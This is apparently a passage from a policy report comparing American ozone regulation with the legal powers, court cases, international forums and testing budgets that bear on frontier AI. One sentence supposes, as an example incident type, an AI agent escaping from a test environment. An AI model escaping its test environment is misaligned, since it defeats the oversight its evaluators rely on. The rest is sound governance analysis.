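When Reagan's Cabinet argued about CFCs in 1987, American law already required EPA to propose limits on the chemicals if it judged them dangerous, and private citizens could sue the agency for neglecting that duty. No federal law gives officials a similar duty for AI. They have instead used powers that Congress created for war production, foreign trade and military purchasing. These powers apply more easily to foreign rivals and government suppliers than to an American company training a new model at home.

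### From spray cans to a complete phase-out

For the 1978 ban on CFC sprays, the EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act, a general law on dangerous chemicals, and the Food and Drug Administration used its powers over food, drugs and cosmetics.

In 1977 Congress gave EPA a more specific power by amending the Clean Air Act. The amendment required the agency's administrator to propose rules for anything that "in his judgment may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if the effect might endanger public health or welfare. He did not have to prove that anyone had been harmed. The State Department papers that Benedick circulated in June 1987 describe this as a low threshold compared with other environmental laws.

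In 1980 EPA announced it was considering limits on the other uses of CFCs, but it did not follow up after Reagan took office. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued EPA in 1984. The two sides settled, and a court ordered EPA to publish a proposed decision by May 1, 1987, and a final one by November 1. By May 1987 the deadline for the proposal had moved to December 1, which allowed negotiators to finish the treaty first.

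The lawsuit and bills in both houses of Congress calling for American cuts of up to 95 percent made more credible Shultz's warning that American industry might face controls alone if the talks failed. The court order did not guarantee strict limits, since EPA could have decided that no new rule was necessary. But the agency would have had to defend that decision in public, and NRDC could have challenged it.

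EPA proposed its rule in December 1987 and published the final version in August 1988. Each producer and importer received allowances based on its 1986 business, and these allowances would shrink in step with the Montreal Protocol. Anyone could comment on the proposal, including manufacturers, and a court could overturn the rule if EPA ignored a serious objection. This process made the rule easier to defend but no stricter than the treaty. New science had more effect. About six weeks after the final rule, EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, called for a complete phase-out because the Ozone Trends Panel had found more depletion than computer models had predicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

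In Title VI of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress required most CFC production to end by 2000. EPA had to speed up the phase-out if the science required it, if industry could manage it, or if the Montreal Protocol became stricter. Anyone could petition for a faster schedule, and EPA had 180 days to answer. Environmental groups petitioned in late 1991, and in February 1992 President George H. W. Bush moved the deadline to the end of 1995. Alarming new measurements over the northern hemisphere probably influenced him more than the petition did.

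National security is grounds for an exception to the limits in Title VI. The president may exempt CFC-114 and three halons at particular sites if the armed forces need them and have no adequate substitute. Each exemption lasts at most a year, and the president must explain it to Congress.

Court review did not always favour stricter limits. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) rejected NRDC's complaint that EPA had allowed more of the pesticide methyl bromide than the treaty's members had agreed to. It held that the members' later decisions were not binding American law. In 2017 the same court ruled that EPA could not use Title VI to make companies give up hydrofluorocarbons, such as HFC-134a, if they had already switched to them. Congress had to pass a separate law in 2020 to limit them. The citizen suit is the best evidence that legal procedure pushed ozone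 policy towards limits, because it restarted work that the agency had let drop.

### The powers used for AI

The four main American security powers over AI differ in what sets them off and whom they bind.

| Power | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025 | Training, or planning to train, a model above a set amount of computing | American developers | Courts, within limits, and Congress when it renews the act |
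| Export controls | Sending a controlled item abroad or to certain customers | Exporters and foreign buyers | Mainly the Commerce Department, since Congress closed off most court review |
| Emergency economic powers | A presidential finding of an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat | People under American jurisdiction who deal with the foreign parties concerned | Courts, and Congress, which can end the emergency |
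| Supply-chain designation | A finding that a supplier's product puts government systems at risk | The supplier and contractors on the affected work | Federal courts |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. One section lets the government demand information about industry's ability to supply the armed forces. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to make developers report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including how they protected the weights and how the models did in safety tests. Anyone who wilfully refused risked a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. But a company that reported an alarming result could continue training. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024 and had not finished it when Trump revoked the order four months later.

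Export controls have lasted longer, although officials keep changing them. The Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China, and this requirement is still in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In January 2025 the Biden administration added worldwide controls that also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of these controls, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the new requirements.

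In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. It now considers each licence application individually instead of refusing by default. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions include testing in the United States and proof that American customers have enough chips.

In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) tightened the controls again with a rule on remote access to chips. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced chips if it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on November 19, the day it was published, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule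 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By contrast, EPA took about eight months to turn its CFC proposal into a final rule.

Presidents have used emergency economic powers mainly to control money and data that cross borders. In August 2023 Biden declared an emergency over Chinese military technology and ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI companies. Courts can block such orders. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because Congress had excluded the exchange of informational materials from the emergency law.

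Foreign companies can also challenge a security listing in court. In August 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel partly reversed a ruling against DJI, a Chinese drone maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company (Garcia, 2026).

### The Anthropic case

The most contested use of a security power over AI has been against an American company. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out a largely undisputed history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibitions were only contractual, because Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model or block uses it disliked.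 While they were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company on February 24, 2026, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

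Biden had used the same act to make developers report on dangers, and Hegseth was now threatening to use it to force a developer to remove its limits. The power to give companies orders can support or weaken restraint, depending on who holds it.

Anthropic refused. A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers later described a narrower ban to the California court, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

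Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the two designations were made under different laws. One law covers purchases for military systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation under it before Judge Rita Lin in California. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Lin suspended the first designation in March, but the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war.

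On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied heavily on a claim the government no longer defended, that Anthropic could secretly reach into the software. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract with the company they treated as a saboteur, and were discussing the use of Mythos. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties.

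Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He agreed that invoking national security cannot end court review, but argued that the armed forces cannot plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. His argument is a good reason to refuse a contract with Anthropic, but a weaker one for stopping other companies from working with it.

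On September 25 a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the case depended on the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk as a danger that someone will sabotage, "manipulate" or otherwise interfere with a system. Anthropic said this meant hostile acts. The majority gave the words their neutral dictionary meanings, so that "deny" could mean declining to allow something, and held that the company's motives did not matter.

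Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with deception and subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce terms the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argued that Congress's words point to a narrower purpose.

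Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Axios expected the government to appeal the California decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the other case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three reversals are weak evidence for that prediction, since appeals courts turn down most requests for a full-court rehearing.

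The case strongly supports one part of the argument against security framing, that it makes dissent look like disloyalty. Anthropic tried to limit how its product could be used, and officials called the company a security threat. But the dispute was about military use, and nobody was asking Anthropic or the Pentagon to slow the development of more capable models. The courts also seriously considered Anthropic's arguments, although the designation before the D.C. Circuit has remained in force since March. The case may affect safety reporting too, because Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is building the government's incident-reporting system for AI companies.

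### China's controls abroad and at home

China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

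The draft would bind China's own developers, but only by restricting where they send their technology. A company could train the world's most powerful model in Shanghai without breaking these rules. The exemption also covers the open models through which much Chinese AI reaches other countries.

China's domestic rules go further. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can therefore delay a Chinese model's release, which counts as restraint even though much of the assessment concerns political content. American federal officials have no general power to delay a model's release.

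### Why security powers reach rivals first

American practice since 2025 largely supports the claim that security powers restrain rivals and suppliers more than a state's own developers. The November rule, for example, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but Morrison Foerster notes that it exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters, subject to reporting. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia on easier terms than a Malaysian company can. Export controls cost American chip makers sales but leave American AI developers free to train models.

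The wording of the laws explains much of this. Export controls apply only to exports, emergency economic powers require a foreign threat, and supply-chain laws cover what the government buys. An official who decides that AI is a security problem and looks for legal powers will mostly find ones that act on somebody else. This can happen even if the official is more worried about the technology than about China.

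Congress can use security law to restrict domestic companies. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb, and private companies could not produce it for themselves. Congress allowed private reactors only in 1954, under licence. No environmental law has restricted an American industry so completely. But the act did not restrain the government, which went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons. A similar law for AI could stop private developers while leaving a government project free to continue.

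### What could limit training at home

The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the president power over domestic AI training. It lets the president direct materials, services and facilities towards national defence, and a president might argue that this includes moving chips or electricity away from a dangerous training run. Nobody has used the act this way for AI, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to let a president stop a company's research with a law for increasing military supplies. The Supreme Court took a strict view of presidential power in 1952, when it ruled that Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

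Such an order would also be easy to reverse. The 2023 reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, because the next president could revoke it without Congress. The 1977 ozone provision survived Reagan's early efforts to reduce regulation, because EPA could not repeal an act of Congress and NRDC could ask a court to enforce it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that bringing AI into conventional policymaking is essential for effective regulation, and the ozone history supports them to the extent that the rule Congress enacted lasted longer.

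Existing environmental law can delay a data centre, but only over its pollution. In June 2025 the civil-rights group NAACP gave notice that it would sue Elon Musk's company xAI under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines in Memphis. xAI could train the same model without this legal challenge if it had cleaner electricity.

Members of Congress have proposed direct limits. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar the release of advanced models unless their developers took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objects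 in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the definition would cover existing systems. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Neither bill has become law, nor has the plan Amodei outlined in November.

A bill closer to the 1977 ozone provision would order an agency to limit any model that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger the public, and let citizens sue if the agency failed to act. Those suits would be harder to win than NRDC's because plaintiffs would need evidence of the danger, much of which is now secret, and federal courts usually require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own.

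Ordinary statutes are also slow. Eleven years passed between the 1977 provision and EPA's general rule on CFCs, while AI companies release new models every few months. But a statute can include emergency powers. The Clean Air Act allows EPA to order an immediate stop to pollution that poses an imminent and substantial danger. The order expires after 60 days unless the agency has gone to court. Congress could give an AI regulator the same power to halt a training run, with the same deadline for justifying the order to a judge.

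## Where states negotiate

A domestic law applies only to the companies that one government can regulate, so when several countries develop a dangerous technology, their governments need somewhere to agree on limits. Governments negotiated ozone limits through the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a small body in Nairobi that had no power to compel them. They discuss AI in at least eight forums with different members, none of which has produced a binding limit on the development of frontier models.

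### How UNEP ran the ozone talks

UNEP had worked on ozone for a decade before governments met in Montreal. It adopted a plan for research and monitoring in 1977 and began work on a treaty after a decision in 1981, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a history from the sustainable-development think tank IISD. The resulting Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits because governments could not agree on any. They asked UNEP to hold workshops on the science and economics and then reconvene the talks. The Stimson Center reports that industry representatives were, for the first time, more than observers at these workshops. Officials could therefore question manufacturers' estimates before anyone had to defend a national position.

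Formal talks resumed in Geneva in December 1986 and continued in Vienna in February, Geneva in April and Montreal in September. Özçelik (2021), in *Ozone Diplomacy, Ozone Regime Negotiations, and the Arctic*, counts 19 industrialized and 6 developing countries at the first session, 22 industrialized and 11 developing in April, and a total of 55 in Montreal. Eleven industry organizations and six environmental groups also went to Montreal. Diplomats and environment officials led the American and British teams.

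Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's director, had no vote in these talks. He held closed-door meetings, where he learned what the most reluctant delegates could accept, and then made his own proposals. A government could accept one of these without appearing to give in to Washington or Brussels. He also insisted publicly that governments would sign a protocol in the autumn of 1987, which gave them a deadline.

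The "chairman's text" from the April session left open whether the disputed 30 percent cut would be automatic or need a majority vote. Governments could argue about that clause while treating much of the rest as provisionally settled.

They also disagreed about what to count. The papers that Benedick circulated list several options, including capping production alone and capping consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The European Community, which exported about a third of its output, wanted to cap production. Under that rule, an American company could win a European company's foreign customers only by selling less at home. The United States preferred to cap consumption, which left exporters free to compete. The final treaty limited both. American and European delegates settled the last points with Tolba in the early hours of the final morning.

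A single secretariat at UNEP in Nairobi serves both ozone treaties. The parties to the protocol meet every year and can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by vote, or add new chemicals through amendments that each country must ratify. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline for ending CFC production in industrialized countries from 2000 to 1996 and set a 1994 deadline for halons. A committee of ten governments examines cases of non-compliance. Seven developing and seven industrialized countries run the fund that pays for the transition away from these chemicals, and either group can block a decision.

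UNEP's methods only partly explain the success of the ozone negotiations. Özçelik considers American economic power the most important structural factor, since the United States had a huge market and Congress was threatening trade sanctions. A similar secretariat for AI would have much less leverage if the strongest country opposed limits.

### The forums for AI

Governments have divided the subject of AI among forums that differ in membership and in whether they discuss weapons.

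| Forum | Convener and usual lead officials | Members | Main results | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | A new host each time; leaders' offices and technology ministries | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, many more since | Voluntary declarations and company promises | Largely left out |
| Network of government AI institutes | Britain coordinates; science and commerce departments | Nine countries and the EU at its launch, without China | Joint tests and shared methods | Left out |
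| UN Global Dialogue | UN; foreign and technology ministries | All UN members | Discussion | Excluded |
| General Assembly | UN; diplomats | All UN members | Non-binding resolutions | Included in its disarmament work |
| Security Council | UN; diplomats | 15 countries | Debates | Included |
| Military-AI conferences | The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain; foreign and defence ministries | Any willing country | Voluntary declarations | The only subject |
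| World AI Cooperation Organization | China; foreign ministry | Open to other countries | A 2025 proposal | Not the focus |
| US–China talks | The two leaders; recently the Treasury on the American side | Two countries | A dialogue, an incident channel and a statement on human involvement | Partly included |

The AI summits have become larger and less concerned with danger. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States and China signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This is the nearest the summits have come to restraint, and it came from companies rather than governments. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain rejected.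 In New Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

The network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have tested models together in several languages and compared ways of testing AI agents. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". They can recommend a test but cannot make anyone act on the result.

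The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and its scientific panel in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. It scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly discusses military AI separately. In December 2024 it approved a resolution on military AI, which mainly asked countries for their views, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. The Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, at Britain's initiative, and South Korea led a high-level debate there in September 2025. Neither meeting produced a binding decision.

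The United States and China, the two most important countries at the military-AI conferences, have stopped endorsing the documents these conferences produce. Both endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. The United States supported the Seoul document in 2024, but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

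China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology with poorer countries. Such a body could spread the benefits of AI, but it might not slow AI development.

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI that is now open for signature. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence.

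### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Under Trump the talks moved closer to trade policy. In September 2026 officials discussed AI during economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the countries' first AI dialogue, overlooking the Geneva meeting. She noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

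Days later the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report from ChinaTechNews, quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the American text refers to "SI", for super intelligence, and the Chinese text to "AI". CBS News reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the American term.

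Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue on November 10. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

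Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks. The leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was unresolved. AsiaOne reported that three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

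### What the choice of forum changes

Suppose American officials consider asking developers to wait 60 days before releasing a model with strong hacking abilities. In the network of institutes, the wait would count as good testing practice, and no one would expect anything in return. In trade consultations, it would be a concession, and the Americans might ask China to buy more farm goods or drop a demand for better chips. In arms-control talks, they would want China to accept an equal delay and a way to verify it.

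Trade talks let negotiators offer more kinds of compensation, which could help if China cares more about chips than about the delay itself. But a quarrel over tariffs could then put the delay at risk. Ozone negotiators had a simpler task because they compared cuts in the same chemicals. They still had to satisfy developing countries, which accepted limits in return for extra time and, later, money.

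The forum also affects who hears the evidence. A diplomat at the UN Global Dialogue is unlikely to have seen the NSA's classified test results. An intelligence official at a closed meeting might have seen them, but the companies and independent scientists who could challenge them would probably be absent. UNEP avoided much of this problem by discussing published science in open workshops and negotiating the difficult issues in small private groups.

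Most forums where states negotiate over AI separate civilian from military systems, although the same model can write software for a bank and help an army plan an attack. Rules on military use leave companies free to train more powerful models. Limiting the training of frontier models could cover both kinds of use, but only if governments did not exempt their own military projects.

The Montreal Protocol covered military use more easily because it limited national production and consumption of each chemical, whoever used it. Halons in a tank's fire extinguisher counted the same as halons in a computer room. The armed forces won more lenient treatment for halons in 1987, but environment officials and diplomats still negotiated limits on a substance the military valued. A civilian forum can therefore restrain military users if it controls something they share with everyone else. Chips and large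 training runs are the closest equivalents for AI.

### Different objects or rival powers

Guo and Zhang offer an explanation for weak results that doesn't depend on rivalry. They argue that the European Union governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. Officials use words such as "safety" for all three, so they can agree on a statement and then find that it requires different things in each place. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and believe it would obstruct coordination even if everyone sincerely wanted to coordinate.

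If the American and Chinese governments never agree on what counts as an incident, both could follow the incident channel's rules and still tell each other little of use. American officials might report an AI agent that escaped from a test environment, while Chinese officials might think it more urgent to report a chatbot that spread a rumour and caused a panic.

The explanation accounts less well for the lack of limits on development. The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reason is based on rivalry, and a shared definition of safety would not remove it. The membership of the institutes' network also fits rivalry. Countries with different legal systems, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the members of the EU, have tested models together, while China remains outside.

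Rivalry does not fully explain who signed the Paris statement either. Britain, a close American ally, refused to sign, while China signed alongside most of Europe. British officials said the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, a complaint that fits Guo and Zhang's account better. The American refusal may have had more to do with Trump's dislike of regulation, European as well as Chinese, than with rivalry.

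Guo and Zhang studied domestic policy texts, not records of negotiations, so they could not observe whether differences in meaning cause talks to fail. The ozone talks also suggest that governments can start negotiating before they agree on what to regulate. In December 1986 they disagreed about which chemicals to cover and whether to count production or consumption, but nine months later they had a common formula. They had the advantage, however, of regulating something they could weigh. AI negotiators might do better to start with something similarly concrete, such as the number of advanced chips in a data centre, than with a definition of safety.

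On current evidence, rivalry and American opposition to regulation best explain why governments have not limited frontier AI, and differences in meaning help explain why their agreements are vague. Negotiations over a list of reportable incidents would help show whether rivalry or differences in meaning is the greater obstacle. If officials agreed on definitions but refused to share the information, rivalry would be the likelier obstacle. If they shared information freely but kept reporting different kinds of event, Guo and Zhang's case about differences in meaning would be stronger.

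### The case for a security forum

A body modelled on UNEP would include nearly every country, but only a few governments could stop the training of a frontier model today, above all those of the United States and China. Supporters of a security forum argue that these governments are more likely to agree on limits if they send officials who can make commitments on behalf of their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Such officials can discuss classified evidence and have experience checking whether a rival keeps its promises. A security forum can also have a permanent institution. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission to deal privately with complaints about compliance with their missile treaties.

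The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a partial precedent. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks, and more than a hundred countries had signed it by the end of the year. But the same three governments had negotiated in Geneva from 1958 to early 1962 without success, so a small forum was not enough by itself. A larger committee of eighteen countries then failed too. The Moscow talks moved quickly partly because the negotiators dropped underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

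The AI talks so far offer little evidence that security officials do better. The National Security Council helped lead the 2024 talks and the Treasury has been prominent in the 2026 talks, but neither round has limited the development of new models. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the United States and China also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, but announced the AI incident channel separately. The military-AI conferences are also security forums, and both countries declined to sign the latest declaration there. A forum's subject appears to matter less than whether both governments are willing to accept a limit.

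A small forum also has a drawback that grows with time, because countries outside it have no reason to feel bound by its rules, and some may soon be able to build dangerous models themselves or run ones that others have released. UNEP gave such countries a place in the ozone negotiations before most of them made many CFCs. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit in private, they would still need a wider body to bring in other countries, keep the records and revise the limit as models improved. In UNEP's talks, similarly, a few delegation heads negotiated the hardest terms in Brussels before 55 countries met in Montreal.

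## Whether security ownership brings resources and authority

If the United States and China agreed on a limit, someone would have to test the models it covered. Testing would require money, engineers whom industry would pay far more, secure computers, and access to models before their release. Supporters of security-led AI policy argue that only security institutions can provide all of these. Britain and the United States offer a first check on that claim, because both put their main public testing bodies in civilian departments, but the two countries funded them very differently.

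### Two testing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities. Its policy and operations teams include people from the national-security community. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

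The American centre, CAISI, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the figure at $11 million and the administration's request for the 2027 financial year at $28 million. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million and estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million.

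Neither body belongs to a security agency, so ownership cannot explain this gap. Britain put £100 million into the institute's forerunner in 2023, well before "security" entered the name, so the word does not explain it either. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had made AI safety a personal priority, which probably mattered more.

Security arguments help civilian bodies ask for money. IFP points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35A fighter. The 2027 request would more than double the centre's budget while cutting that of NIST, its parent agency, by 28 percent, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. The request is still only a third of what IFP thinks necessary.

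Security agencies have classified knowledge of nuclear weapons and foreign hackers' methods that civilian testers lack. Civilian testers can rely on other agencies for some of this knowledge, as the Commerce Department did when it left testing models for nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. The NSA has no more power than Commerce to demand access to unreleased models, but companies may find it harder to refuse an agency of the Pentagon, which buys their products. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each, about 18 times the centre's annual budget.

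### What ozone policy needed

Ozone policy in the 1980s required little money for officials but a good deal for science. A small group at EPA under John Hoffman produced the agency's risk assessment. Much of the research came from NASA and NOAA. Congress had told NASA in 1975 to study the upper atmosphere, and NOAA chemist Susan Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986.

None of them needed access to secret information. CFCs were sold openly, so any chemist could buy a sample and measure how ultraviolet light broke it apart. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic with an instrument he had built. Companies kept their production figures confidential, but an accounting firm collected them and published the totals. The totals left out Soviet and Chinese production, which made forecasts less certain but did not prevent them.

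The armed forces helped without running the policy. The US Navy flew people and supplies for the American Antarctic programme. In 1987 NASA flew the ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, into the ozone hole, where its instruments measured a sharp fall in ozone as chlorine monoxide rose. The scientists published this result, which was strong evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone.

A civilian agency with support in Congress could obtain expensive equipment for ozone research. NASA's Upper Atmosphere Research Satellite, launched in 1991, cost about $750 million. However, NASA's standing came partly from the Cold War.

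The largest expense came after the treaty. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, with up to $240 million for its first three years. The Bush administration at first refused to contribute new money but relented shortly before the London meeting. Governments agreed to give the fund $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

The fund pays the "incremental cost" of a change, meaning the extra expense it causes a factory. Suppose a refrigerator maker must spend $3 million on equipment that works without CFCs, but would have spent $1 million replacing its old machines anyway. The fund would cover the other $2 million. This pays directly for restraint, because the factory stops using CFCs in return. No government body has a comparable budget for paying AI developers to hold back.

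### Spending on testing and on buying AI

The security argument would be stronger if the best-funded agencies spent much of their money on testing whether AI is safe. Published spending figures allow only rough comparisons between what agencies spend on testing AI and what they spend on buying it.

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) searched American government contracts for the term "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Agencies committed $7.2 billion between September 2023 and March 2026. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion if the government used them in full, and the Defense Department accounted for almost 99 percent of that potential value. GovWin IQ's market analysis, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), counted $5.6 billion in commitments over financial years 2022 to 2024.

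The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones and other autonomous systems, received $225.9 million in 2026. The Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

| Measure of buying | Amount per year | American centre's budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contracts, late 2023 to early 2026 (Denford and colleagues) | about $2.8 billion | $11 million | about 250 to 1 |
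| AI contracts, 2022 to 2024 (GovWin IQ) | about $1.9 billion | $11 million | about 170 to 1 |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, 2026 | $225.9 million | $11 million | about 21 to 1 |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027 request | up to $54.6 billion | $28 million (request) | about 1,950 to 1 |

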